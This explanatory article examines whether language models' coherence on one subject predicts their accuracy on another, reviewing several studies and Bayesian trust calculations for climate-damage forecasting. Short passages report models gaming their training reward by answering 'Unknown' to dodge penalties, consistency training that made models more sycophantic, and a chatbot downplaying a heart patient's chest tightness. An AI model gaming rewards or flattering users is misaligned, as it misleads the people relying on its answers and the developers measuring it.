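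However, when models differ little in accuracy, any correlation with accuracy will look weaker. The correlation with the Brier score, which also takes the models' probabilities into account, was stronger, at 0.48, with more coherent decoders scoring better. When coherence is measured only on the rules that require probabilities to add up, its rank correlation with the decoders' accuracy is 0.58, though with 14 models the true figure could be from about 0.1 to 0.85. A buyer comparing similar models would probably learn more from those rules than from an overall coherence score.

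## Between models and across domains

A buyer comparing models for election forecasting can use coherence on election questions as a rough guide to accuracy on them. The planners, however, need to know whether models that are more coherent about elections are also more accurate about an unrelated subject, such as climate damage. Researchers have rarely compared models this way, but a few have published enough data for a first comparison.

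### Whether incoherence carries over

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, nine models from 2024 and early 2025 each wrote five true and five false examples of each of 32 concepts, such as the haiku, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. They later judged whether their own texts were true examples. On the paper's incoherence scale, 0 means no contradictions and 1 means as many as guessing would produce.

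| Model | Literary techniques | Game theory | Psychological biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.44 | 1.04 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| o1-mini | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

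*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* does not report how closely the three domains agree, but the scores are enough to calculate it.

| Pair of domains | Correlation, nine models | Rank correlation, nine models | Correlation without Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques and game theory | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Literary techniques and psychological biases | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
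| Game theory and psychological biases | 0.95 | 0.51 | −0.27 |

Two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, account for most of the near-perfect correlation between incoherence in one subject and incoherence in another. They were far more incoherent than the rest in game theory and also did badly elsewhere. Among the other seven models, the correlation is much weaker. Chance errors explain some of this, since these seven scored between 0.00 and 0.12 on psychological biases, with standard errors of up to 0.04. The safest conclusion is that very incoherent models tend to be incoherent in all three subjects, but small differences in one subject are weak evidence of differences in the others.

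All three columns come from the same task. The paper also measured self-contradiction with a second task, based on MMLU exam questions. Each model wrote new questions related to one it had answered correctly, answered them, made a subtly wrong version of each answer, and later graded both versions. On this task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted itself least of the nine models, and GPT-4o was third best. The two measures correlate at −0.52 across the nine models. With so few models that could be chance (95% interval −0.88 to 0.22), but a general trait of coherence should have produced a clearly positive correlation. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across subjects but not across tasks. People showed a similar pattern in choices about risk and food, where their coherence seemed to depend more on the form of a problem than on its subject.

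### Errors in another domain

The same paper reports how often seven of the nine models misjudged examples that people had written or collected. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples, for instance, and psychologists labelled posts from an online forum for signs of bias. The error rates cover only the concepts that a model had defined correctly. The next table correlates each model's incoherence in one domain with its error rate in the same domain or another. If coherence were a sign of competence, the correlations would be positive.

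| Incoherence in | Errors on literary techniques | Errors on game theory | Errors on psychological biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | −0.17 | 0.49 | −0.68 |
| Game theory | −0.43 | 0.24 | −0.65 |
| Psychological biases | −0.38 | 0.33 | −0.44 |

The correlation of −0.43 means that models which contradicted themselves more in game theory made fewer mistakes about literary techniques. Four of the six cross-domain correlations are negative, the opposite of what we would expect if coherence predicted accuracy across domains, but the sign depends entirely on the domain in which mistakes were measured. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had the highest incoherence in all three domains, so the correlations for each domain mostly reflect how well those two models judged other people's examples in it. They did better than average on literary techniques and psychological biases, and slightly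 worse on game theory.

With seven models, chance is a plausible explanation for any correlation weaker than about 0.75 in either direction, and all of these are weaker. The 95% interval around −0.43 runs from −0.89 to 0.48, so a moderate positive link is possible, but the results from these old models don't support one, even within a single domain.

### More consistent models that make more mistakes

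Mancoridis and Hitzig had more data and newer models, and found that more self-consistent models tended to do worse. They tested how well each model agreed with its own output, then compared its score with its record on MedMistakes-Validated, a collection of 215 clinician-confirmed mistakes that AI systems had made in conversations with patients. In one case, a patient with heart disease mentions chest tightness and asks whether it is really anxiety. The model answers that the symptoms fit anxiety and, further down, lists the warning signs that would call for emergency care. The clinicians objected that it should have given urgent safety instructions straight away.

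Mancoridis and Hitzig calculated what share of these mistakes each model repeated for each of 49 medical concepts, such as epilepsy or triage. A mistake that involved three concepts counted as a third of a mistake for each. They dropped Gemini 3 Pro Preview, whose interface closed during the project, and were left with 440 combinations of model and concept. Their equation was

log-odds of repeating a mistake = a + b × exam accuracy + c × self-consistency

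where exam accuracy is the model's score on medical exam questions about the same concept, which averaged 90%. The estimate of c was 1.116. Self-consistency had a standard deviation of 0.21 across the 440 combinations, so an increase of that size multiplies the odds of a mistake by e^(0.21 × 1.116), or about 1.26. A model that would have repeated 50% of the known mistakes would instead repeat 56%. Mancoridis and Hitzig call this the consistency dilemma, because developers want consistent models for automated work in which a model checks its own output.

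The estimate is less certain than 440 observations would suggest, because it rests mainly on differences between only about ten models. When Mancoridis and Hitzig allowed for the similarity of results from the same model, the standard error rose from 0.224 to 0.533 and the p-value rose from below 0.000001 to 0.036. Standard errors of this type tend to be too small with so few models, so the true p-value may be higher still.

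The link also disappears within models. After Mancoridis and Hitzig removed each model's average, c fell to 0.147 (p = 0.66), so a model was no more likely to repeat mistakes on the concepts it handled most consistently. Noise may have hidden a connection. Each model's score for a concept is an average of at most twelve single tests, and the published spreads of those tests imply a Cronbach's alpha of only about 0.2. Scores that unreliable could not show which concepts a model handles inconsistently, even if real differences existed.

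Averages over many concepts are more reliable. When Mancoridis and Hitzig sorted the combinations into four groups, from fewest repeated mistakes to most, the models ranked in much the same order for self-consistency in every group. A model's consistency on epilepsy may therefore predict its mistakes on chest pain about as well as its mistakes on epilepsy. This is a form of transfer between subjects, but a buyer who used it to choose a safe medical model would have chosen badly.

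### Whether the test rewards agreement

A model that tends to approve whatever it sees would also produce this result. It would score well for self-consistency because answering "yes" raises its score on the yes-or-no tests, and it might also agree with a patient who suggests that chest tightness is only anxiety. Three details of the data make this explanation more plausible.

GPT-4o had the worst overall incoherence of the nine models in the earlier paper but was among the most consistent in the newer tests. Half the texts in the earlier paper were deliberately false examples, so a model that always said "yes" would have scored no better than chance. A habit of saying "yes" would cause this reversal, though the concepts and several other features also differed between the tests.

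Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite tendency. It scored a perfect 1.00 when it had to recognise that a list of attributes contained an error. When it had to confirm that its own list was correct, it scored −0.23 on attributes and −0.48 on examples, both worse than chance. It seems to have judged lists faulty whether or not it had been trying to write a faulty one. A tester who wants a careful medical assistant might well prefer that tendency, although this test penalises it.

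Third, the result depends most on a test in which a model gives a correct answer with a deliberately incomplete explanation and must later say that the explanation is incomplete. Without this test, c falls from 1.116 to 0.617 and is no longer distinguishable from zero (p = 0.236). Mancoridis and Hitzig compare the test to medical advice that points in the right direction but omits an urgent step. If that comparison holds, models that notice missing steps should make fewer mistakes, but here they apparently made more. A tendency to say "yes" would explain this. So would a difference in skill, because a strong model may write a complete explanation despite its instructions, truthfully deny that anything is missing, and lose the point. In one published example, GPT-5 lost the point after giving a fairly full explanation of why a girl's knee pain suggested a particular disorder.

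Testers could separate agreement from consistency by asking opposite questions about the same text. A model that says an explanation is both correct and incorrect is agreeing with the question rather than being consistent. Until someone runs this test, the consistency dilemma is a good reason not to choose a medical model by this score, but only weak evidence that coherence itself is associated with error.

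### One general ability or many

Accuracy carries over between subjects much more clearly than coherence does. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, reading, mathematics and specialised knowledge. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for intelligence tests in people. Scores on health questions correlated at 0.98 with scores on law, ethics and philosophy. The weakest correlation, between two sets of elementary mathematics questions, was 0.35. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

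Some of that difference comes from the tests. A model can answer thousands of questions without tiring, so its scores contain less random error than a person's. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. All 12 tests used only text, and none required spatial reasoning, which probably made the models' abilities look more uniform.

The choice of tests can change the number of factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found an average correlation of 0.56 between tests, and identified three separate factors, for reasoning, comprehension and predicting text. More recent analyses support a single factor. In Haznitrama and colleagues' study of 156 models, all ten benchmarks had loadings above 0.76 on that factor.

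General ability alone could make coherence in one domain predict accuracy in another. If it correlates at 0.6 with coherence on elections and at 0.8 with accuracy on climate damage, it would produce a correlation of 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48, between that coherence and that accuracy. This correlation could be somewhat useful to a buyer choosing among models of very different ability, but a benchmark score would be a better guide.

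The reason the general factor exists also matters. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a post from a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguishes a "deep" explanation from a "contingent" one. Under the deep explanation, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. Under the contingent explanation, the abilities are separate, and developers work to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same under both explanations.

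Epoch AI found that one dimension captured about half the variance in its benchmark data. A weaker second dimension distinguished models that were good at working as agents but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that ranked highest on it were all versions of Claude. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents without its models becoming exceptional at mathematics. Krakauer also found a smaller second dimension, which separated basic arithmetic and programming from harder mathematics and science.

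If the deep explanation is right, the planners could expect a generally strong model to be relatively good at forecasting climate damage too. If the contingent one is right, they would have to ask whether the model's developer had worked on that subject, and nobody can train a model on the correct answers to thirty-year forecasts until the thirty years have passed.

Age differences between models inflate all these correlations. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, not much lower than the 0.79 within a category. Epoch AI cautions that models released years apart differ on almost any task. A 2026 model will beat a 2023 model at both law and chemistry, whatever the two subjects have in common. The planners would be choosing among current models, whose strengths may be much less uniform.

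### Coherent preferences and general knowledge

Research on models' preferences comes closer to the comparison the planners need, because it relates coherence on one kind of question to accuracy on another. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. A model is incoherent if it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all trios, since two of the eight possible patterns of choices are cycles. The rate fell as models' MMLU scores rose, and was below 1% for the largest models.

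Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether a single scale of value could account for a model's choices. They gave each outcome an average value μ and a variance σ², so that

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x averages 1, y averages 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. This formula fitted the choices of larger models better.

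MMLU does not test preferences, such as whether a model would like a parrot, so coherence in one domain was associated with accuracy in another. But the 23 models ranged from small to very large, so general capability could easily explain the whole relationship.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, dispute that coherence grows with scale. They took 100 of the same outcomes and wrote six variations of each, three worse and three better. A set about conservation, for example, might run from saving a few members of an endangered species to saving all of them. The model being tested chose 20 times between each version and each of 30 unrelated outcomes. A coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one, and a single exception among the original and its six variations fails the whole set.

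Across 16 models and settings, an average of 59.5% of the sequences passed. The largest version of GPT-5.4 was not the most coherent, with or without reasoning.

| GPT-5.4 version | Sequences passed, reasoning off | Sequences passed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, had a 60.0% pass rate, slightly higher than that of the largest GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 versions but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%. Ajayi and colleagues point out that developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size.

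Coherence also varied widely with the subject. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 passed 90% of the sequences about life and species but only 10% of those about religion. Someone who tested it only on life and species would have greatly overestimated its coherence on religion. The hardest subjects differed from model to model, although religion and personal freedom had the lowest average pass rates.

When these models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97% of the time on average. As in the earlier tests on literary techniques and game theory, a model could be coherent on one form of question and incoherent on another that drew on the same judgment.

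A model can pass the test by ignoring the differences between versions, a weakness similar to that of a forecaster who always answers 0.5. Such a model chooses each version equally often, so its results never dip. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but its choices changed little as the versions improved. Only 58.0% of its sequences showed a statistically significant upward trend, the lowest percentage among the 16 models. Across all 16, the two percentages correlate at −0.54, so high scores may partly reflect indifference between versions. The test is also strict about small dips. An early version of GLM-4.5 without later training passed only 10.1% of sequences, the fewest of any model, although 87.4% of its sequences trended upward.

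Both studies can be right, because Mazeika and colleagues looked for large contradictions among models of very different ability, while Ajayi and colleagues looked for small ones among mostly recent models. Andrews calls the strength of the original finding contested. Neither study compares models of equal general ability, which matters more for the planners than the disagreement does.

GPT-3.5 Turbo was coherent without being equally competent. Its spending choices were almost perfectly consistent in all four domains researchers tested, yet later models far outperform it at nearly everything else. Its consistency extended from risky investments to groceries, but this is not evidence that it invests well. Even this consistency may depend on the setting. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which asking models to act as a particular kind of expert, such as an economist, made their choices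 substantially less consistent.

### What a decisive study would need

A study that answered the planners' question would measure coherence in one domain and accuracy in another, across many models, while holding general capability fixed. The work described so far meets some of these requirements. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* covers several domains but tests few models and does not measure capability. Mancoridis and Hitzig control for exam accuracy, but their coherence tests involve the same concepts as the models' medical mistakes.

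The researchers would need at least three or four domains where the answers are known or soon will be, such as elections, medicine, stock returns and storm damage. To make coherence scores comparable, they would use the same number of questions in each domain, link them by the same rules and choose events of similar probability. Some checks should be ones that a constant answer of 0.5 fails, and others should have "no" as the consistent answer.

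Researchers should split each domain's questions in half, using one half to measure coherence and the other to measure accuracy. If both scores came from the same questions, some of the correlation within a domain would follow from arithmetic alone, making it look stronger than the correlation between domains.

General capability should come from a third set of questions, unrelated to any of these domains. If r(C, A) is the correlation between coherence in one domain and accuracy in another, and G is general capability, the correlation that remains after removing capability is

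r(C, A without G) = (r(C, A) − r(C, G) × r(A, G)) / √((1 − r(C, G)²) × (1 − r(A, G)²))

With the earlier correlations of 0.6 and 0.8 with capability, controlling for capability reduces an observed correlation of 0.48 to zero and one of 0.65 to 0.35.

The measure of capability has to be very reliable. If its reliability were 0.8, the same observed correlation of 0.48 would appear to leave a correlation of 0.16 after controlling for capability, even if capability were the only link. Averaging many benchmarks or correcting for measurement error would reduce this problem.

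To have an 80% chance of detecting a remaining correlation of 0.3, the researchers would need about 85 independent models, or about 30 for a correlation of 0.5. Models from the same developer are not independent, so the real numbers would be higher. Plenty of open models are available, but many are near copies. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 and kept 591 after removing those that were too similar. The models should also come from a short period, perhaps six months, so that newer ones do not beat older ones at everything.

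The researchers could then compare the remaining correlations within domains with those between domains. If coherence is a general trait, both should be positive and about equally strong. If it is local, only the correlations within domains should be positive, and if general capability explains everything, both should be close to zero. The correlations between domains alone would not distinguish the last two possibilities.

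At least one domain should be a subject that developers are unlikely to have trained their models on, because climate damage thirty years from now may be such a subject. Epoch AI proposes a similar test of the general factor, using an unusual benchmark that models have not seen, but notes that outsiders do not know what is in the training data. Models could not have memorised the answers to questions about events after their release, but they could have been trained on similar questions.

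## Whether making a model coherent makes it accurate elsewhere

General capability can explain most correlations between coherence and accuracy across models, because the studies that found them did not change a model's coherence on its own. An experiment can do this. If researchers make a model more coherent and its forecasts improve as a result, coherence helps to cause accuracy. They can also improve the forecasts and check whether the contradictions disappear.

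### Correcting a model's answers

Paleka and colleagues wrote ArbitrageForecaster, a program that makes a model's answers more coherent without retraining it. The program takes a question, such as whether a rail strike will take place, and generates a logically related one, such as whether the strike will not take place. It asks the model the two questions separately. It then finds the coherent prices that would earn a trader the largest guaranteed profit against the model's answers, and returns the price for the original question as the corrected answer.

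Suppose the model gives the strike a 0.10 chance and no strike a 0.60 chance. Its second answer implies a 0.40 chance of a strike. The program averages 0.10 and 0.40 in log-odds and returns about 0.21.

The program can also repeat the process with its corrected answers as the new inputs. With all ten rules, a single round takes 49 model calls per question, and four nested rounds would cost about $2,500 per question even with a cheap model. Paleka and colleagues therefore tested only a few versions, all based on GPT-4o-mini. The next table gives the results after four rounds on questions from news articles. Violations are measured as average guaranteed profit, and lower is better in every column.

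| Rule used to correct answers | Violations of that rule, before and after | Violations of the conditional rule | Average violation, all ten rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation, then paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
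| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Every version became more coherent on the rules it used. The negation version also improved on four other rules, but it got worse on the remaining five, and its violations of the conditional rule more than doubled. Its forecasts also became less accurate. Paleka and colleagues conclude that correcting answers on one rule does not reliably improve accuracy or coherence on other rules.

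The expected-evidence version is the most encouraging, because its average violation fell on all ten rules and its Brier score improved. The paraphrase version also became slightly more accurate. However, both versions combine the answers to several questions, and averaging several estimates often cancels some of their errors. To test whether coherence contributed to the improvement, researchers could compare these versions with a simple average of the model's answers to one repeated question.

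### Why a guaranteed improvement can make forecasts worse

The negation version's worse forecasts are consistent with the theorem that correcting an incoherent set of answers always improves the set's score. The guaranteed gain is often tiny, and it applies to the whole set, while ArbitrageForecaster returns only the answer to the original question. If the strike does not take place, the squared error of that answer rises from 0.01 to 0.046, while the error of the answer to the negated question falls from 0.16 to 0.046. The total error falls, but the reported Brier score includes only the answer to the original question. A model that handles plain questions better than negated ones would lose accuracy in this way, which may be what happened to GPT-4o-mini.

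The program also corrects answers under the logarithmic rule, whereas the Brier score uses squared error. In the earlier example, a forecaster gave a flood a 0.20 chance and no flood a 0.99 chance. If the flood happens, the logarithmic correction raises the total squared error of the two answers from 1.62 to 1.81.

The program also corrects each answer separately, so its corrected answers to different questions can still disagree. Suppose a model answers 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a rewording of it, and 0.7 to a rewording of the rewording. The program uses the second answer to correct the first to 0.55, and the third to correct the second to 0.65.

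### Asking linked questions together

A simpler way to make a model more coherent is to put related questions in the same prompt. Andrews and Sarkar nearly eliminated GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence by asking for all 14 probabilities in one prompt. They also tried asking the questions in pairs. Incoherence fell significantly when each pair consisted of an event and its opposite, but rose significantly when the paired events had a looser logical connection. Asking two questions at once therefore didn't help in itself, but the model became more coherent when the prompt included the questions that most constrained its answer.

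Andrews and Sarkar did not report whether the forecasts also became more accurate, but the prompt with all 14 questions contained no new information about the stock.

The planners could get coherent climate estimates the same way, by asking for the total damage and all its parts at once. The numbers would probably add up, but that would be little evidence of knowledge, as with the students who judged related statements side by side.

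### Training on outcomes

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained a model for accuracy rather than coherence. They used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into some 52,000 questions with known answers, such as which country would host the COP30 climate summit. They used these questions to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the highest-scoring ones more likely. The reward scored each answer separately, based on whether it was right and how well the model's confidence matched the result.

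The trained model nevertheless became more coherent on Paleka and colleagues' questions about events up to 2028, though the size of the improvement is uncertain. The main text reports that violations fell by 44% when measured by guaranteed profit and by 19% when measured against random error. But an appendix reports a 15% fall in guaranteed profit and worse results on the negation check.

Part of the improvement may come from the model becoming more cautious. The profit score penalizes inconsistencies more heavily near 0 and 1, so a model that gives less extreme answers can look more coherent even if those answers still disagree by as many percentage points. Training did make the model less certain. In one example, it had to name the country that would face a new 25% US tariff, and the correct answer was India. Before training, it answered South Korea with 85% confidence. Partway through,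 it gave the same answer with 60% confidence, and later it was still wrong but only 30% confident.

This caution carried over to other subjects. After training on news, the model was also better calibrated on a test of short factual questions and on two sets of exam questions. Its accuracy improved less evenly. On questions from the *Guardian*, the share of correct answers rose from 21.7% to 33.3% for world news (20 questions) but stayed at 43.2% for sport (37 questions). These samples are small, but they suggest that learning when to be less confident can carry over to more subjects than learning what will happen. A model trained on election outcomes might therefore give the planners more sensible confidence levels on climate damage without giving them better estimates.

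### Training on coherent examples

Another approach is to train a model on examples from an ideally rational reasoner. Andrews describes a 2026 study by Linlu Qiu and colleagues, *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models*. They found that language models failed to apply Bayes' rule correctly, then trained models to imitate the predictions of a program that did. The models improved greatly, and the improvement carried over to new tasks.

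This is the clearest sign that a skill related to coherence can transfer. But a program that starts from suitable assumptions and applies Bayes' rule to the evidence makes predictions that are good as well as consistent. The models may have learned from both qualities, so their improvement does not show what training for coherence alone would do.

In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) used coherent choices instead of probabilities. They trained Chronos-2, Amazon's time-series forecasting model, on the purchases of 40,000 simulated consumers. A program generated each consumer's choices by dividing a budget at random among three goods, and rejected any choice that contradicted the earlier ones under GARP, an axiom of consistent choice.

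Aguiar and Kashaev then tested the model on 154 real people who had each made 50 such choices in an experiment. They gave the model each person's first 35 choices and the prices that person faced later, and the model predicted what the person would choose at those prices. The next table gives the average distance between the predicted and actual choices.

| Number of choices predicted | Random choice within the budget | Before training | After training | Reduction from training |
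|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.48 | 20.53 | 14.09 | 31% |
| 5 | 29.98 | 16.97 | 14.04 | 17% |
| 10 | 29.75 | 16.83 | 13.92 | 17% |
| 15 | 29.95 | 17.29 | 14.23 | 18% |

Only 20 of the 154 people were fully coherent, so training the model on perfectly coherent consumers helped it predict less coherent ones. But when the model had to predict ten choices, its predictions got worse for 33 people.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from coherence. The invented data showed the model what budgets are and how prices limit quantities, which it may not have learned from other series. Aguiar and Kashaev could have tested this by generating a second set of consumers without rejecting the contradictory choices, but did not. They measured how well the model predicted other people's choices, not whether its own answers became more coherent. Both the training and the test concerned dividing a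 budget among three goods.

### Training without correct answers

A method called internal coherence maximization trains a model on its own answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for large datasets. The model first labels a collection of examples, for instance by marking proposed solutions as right or wrong. A program removes contradictions among the labels, such as two different answers to the same sum both marked right. It then divides the examples into groups, trains a copy of the model on all the groups but one, and uses that copy to relabel the group left out. After doing this for every group, it trains the model on the new labels and repeats the cycle. Labels tend to survive if the model can predict them from the others.

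According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), this method and several similar ones have matched the results of training on correct labels. This is the strongest evidence that pursuing coherence can make a model more accurate. But "coherence" has a broader meaning here, roughly how probable the model finds its answers as a whole. A set of answers can therefore obey every rule of probability and still score badly on this measure.

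The same paper proves that such self-improvement succeeds when the original model already closely approximates the process that produced the data. Training can then bring out knowledge that the model has but does not always use. This condition matters for the planners because a model that has learned a wrong figure for sea-level rise could apply it more consistently after training.

### The case for optimising self-consistency

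Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train models for consistency as a matter of course. Standard training scores each answer separately, so it can miss faults that appear only when someone compares several answers. For example, a model may change its answer to suit the opinion a user has expressed, and each answer may look reasonable in isolation. Pres and colleagues propose adding a second term to the usual training objective:

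total objective = usual objective + λ × average consistency of related answers

The consistency of a pair could be 0 if the answers agree and −1 if they don't. The number λ sets how much consistency counts.

Pres and colleagues give practical reasons for this. Developers have already used much of the text available on the internet, and a consistency score often needs no answer key. It is also easier to judge whether two answers agree than to write a correct one. They hope that training models on some kinds of consistency will make them consistent in other ways, much as training models to follow certain instructions taught them to follow instructions in general. If so, consistency training on elections could make a model more coherent about climate. They present this as a possibility and do not test it. Even if the model's climate estimates became more coherent, they would not necessarily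 be more accurate.

Pres and colleagues also acknowledge that a model could avoid contradictions by giving only vague or cautious answers, and that strict consistency could make it worse at tasks where the right answer depends on context. They cite a 2026 study by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made some experimental models more likely to agree with users. To avoid empty answers, they recommend combining consistency training with the usual training or limiting how far the model can move from its original behaviour.

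### When the score becomes the target

Training for coherence can also make a coherence score less informative. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes a worse guide once people optimise it. Paleka and colleagues warn that this could happen to their checks. For example, the negation version of ArbitrageForecaster improved ninefold on the negation rule while its forecasts got worse.

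Half of the 100 imaginary models were accurate about climate, but among those that were coherent on elections, 67% were. If developers train all 100 to pass the election checks without changing their accuracy on climate, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being accurate about climate, the same as a model chosen at random.

Using more checks makes the score harder to game. Paleka and colleagues suggest having a second system search for checks that the model is likely to fail. Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the linear program to calculate rewards, which would catch a model that always answers 0.5. But a model that always treated the four ranges of stock returns as equally likely would get a perfect coherence score without using any information about the stock. Andrews accepts this limitation and recommends coherence penalties only alongside other training signals.

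Rewards based on real outcomes can have similar problems. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded their model only by a version of the Brier score, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, which earned no reward but avoided the risk of a penalty. Adding a reward for correct answers cut this to about 4%. They could see the problem because they knew the correct answers. Nobody could add the second reward for predictions about climate damage in thirty years, because the correct answers aren't known yet.

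### Which way the cause runs

Training a model on outcomes made it more coherent, but correcting a model's contradictions did not reliably make it more accurate. The simplest explanation is that knowledge produces both accuracy and coherence. As a model learns more about a subject, its answers get closer to the truth, and answers close to the truth cannot contradict one another by much. Removing a contradiction does not add knowledge, because many different sets of forecasts are coherent and most of them are wrong.

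Some of this asymmetry is a matter of logic and would appear in any reasoner. The two experiments are also hard to compare, because Chandak and colleagues gave their model thousands of new facts and changed how it reasons, whereas ArbitrageForecaster only adjusted the answers of an older, unchanged model. Training a model to be coherent might change its reasoning more deeply, and the results of internal coherence maximization suggest that such training can help when the model already has the relevant knowledge.

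None of these experiments made a model coherent on one subject and then measured its accuracy on an unrelated one. Researchers could do so by training one copy of a model only to give coherent answers to a set of election questions, training a second copy on the outcomes, and leaving a third unchanged. They would then test all three on a different subject with known answers, such as storm damage. If the copy trained for coherence forecast storm damage better than the untrained one, coherence would be a general trait that developers could teach. If only the copy trained on outcomes improved, the planners would have more reason to check how often a model's past forecasts came true than how consistent its answers are.

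## How far to trust a model where nobody can check its answers

The planners can't wait for that experiment, but they can work out how much a passed coherence check should change their minds. Suppose they call a model reliable if its estimates of coastal damage are within a factor of two of the truth. Before running any checks, they give their model a 0.70 chance of being reliable, and they think a reliable model has a 0.9 chance of passing. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) By Bayes' theorem,

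trust after a pass = (0.70 × 0.9) / (0.70 × 0.9 + 0.30 × q)

where trust is the probability that the model is reliable and q is the chance that an unreliable model passes.

| Checks | q | Trust after a pass | Trust after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| On elections, if coherence there is unrelated to reliability on climate | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| On elections, if coherence there is partly a general trait | 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
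| On climate damage itself | 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.23 |

If unreliable models pass the election checks as often as reliable ones, the planners learn nothing from the checks. They should expect this if coherence is local to a domain, or if general capability is the only link between coherence and accuracy and they already used the model's benchmark scores to arrive at 0.70. In the second case, they would learn little even from checks on climate damage, and q would be well above 0.2. A pass would lower their trust if q exceeded 0.9, as in Mancoridis and Hitzig's medical data, where more self-consistent models repeated more known mistakes.

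When q is 0.6, a failure changes trust more than a pass does, because reliable models seldom fail. The election checks may therefore be more useful to the planners for rejecting models than for justifying reliance on one.

The trust required depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If acting on a bad estimate does nine times as much harm as acting on a good one does good, the planners should act only when trust is above 0.90. Only a pass on climate damage itself raises trust above that level, and only by a small margin.

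### Estimating the numbers

The planners can estimate both pass rates from models whose accuracy they can measure. They would choose a subject that resembles climate damage but has known answers, such as recent storm losses, and use it to sort similarly capable models into reliable and unreliable groups. They would then run the coherence checks on every model and calculate the share of each group that passes. To find out how well checks on elections predict accuracy on storm losses, they would run the checks on election questions but keep the same groups.

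Estimates from such counts will be rough. If 4 of 20 unreliable models pass, the estimate of q is 0.2, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.44. Trust after a pass could be anywhere from 0.83 to 0.97, so the planners couldn't be sure it was above 0.90.

The starting figure of 0.70 is harder to estimate and matters just as much. The planners could base it on how often similarly capable models have been reliable on the most similar subjects with known answers, then lower it because thirty years is a long time. If they had started at 0.30, a pass on climate damage would have raised trust only to 0.66.

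The same evidence should not be counted twice. Passing two sets of election checks with q at 0.6 would raise trust from 0.70 to 0.84 if the results were independent for models of each kind. If every model that passes one set also passes the other, trust stays at the 0.78 reached after the first set.

These estimates all assume that coherence is related to reliability in the same way for thirty-year climate damage as for storm losses. Nobody can test that assumption yet, so the calculation makes the planners' extrapolation explicit but doesn't remove it.

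### Exams designed for people

Most people judge a model much as they would judge a person, and with people a short test is often enough. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* explains why. People misunderstand a concept in only a few of the countless possible ways, and they do so systematically. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner can therefore choose a small set of questions, which the paper calls a keystone set, that only a person who understands the concept will answer correctly.

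For example, ten yes-or-no questions about a concept can be answered in 1,024 ways, only one of which is entirely right. If people make only four of the 1,023 possible patterns of mistakes, and each of the four includes a mistake on question 1 or question 2, those two questions are enough to identify everyone who understands the concept. But if a model could produce any pattern, 255 wrong ones would remain possible after it answered both questions correctly, so the two-question exam works for models only if their misunderstandings are like people's.

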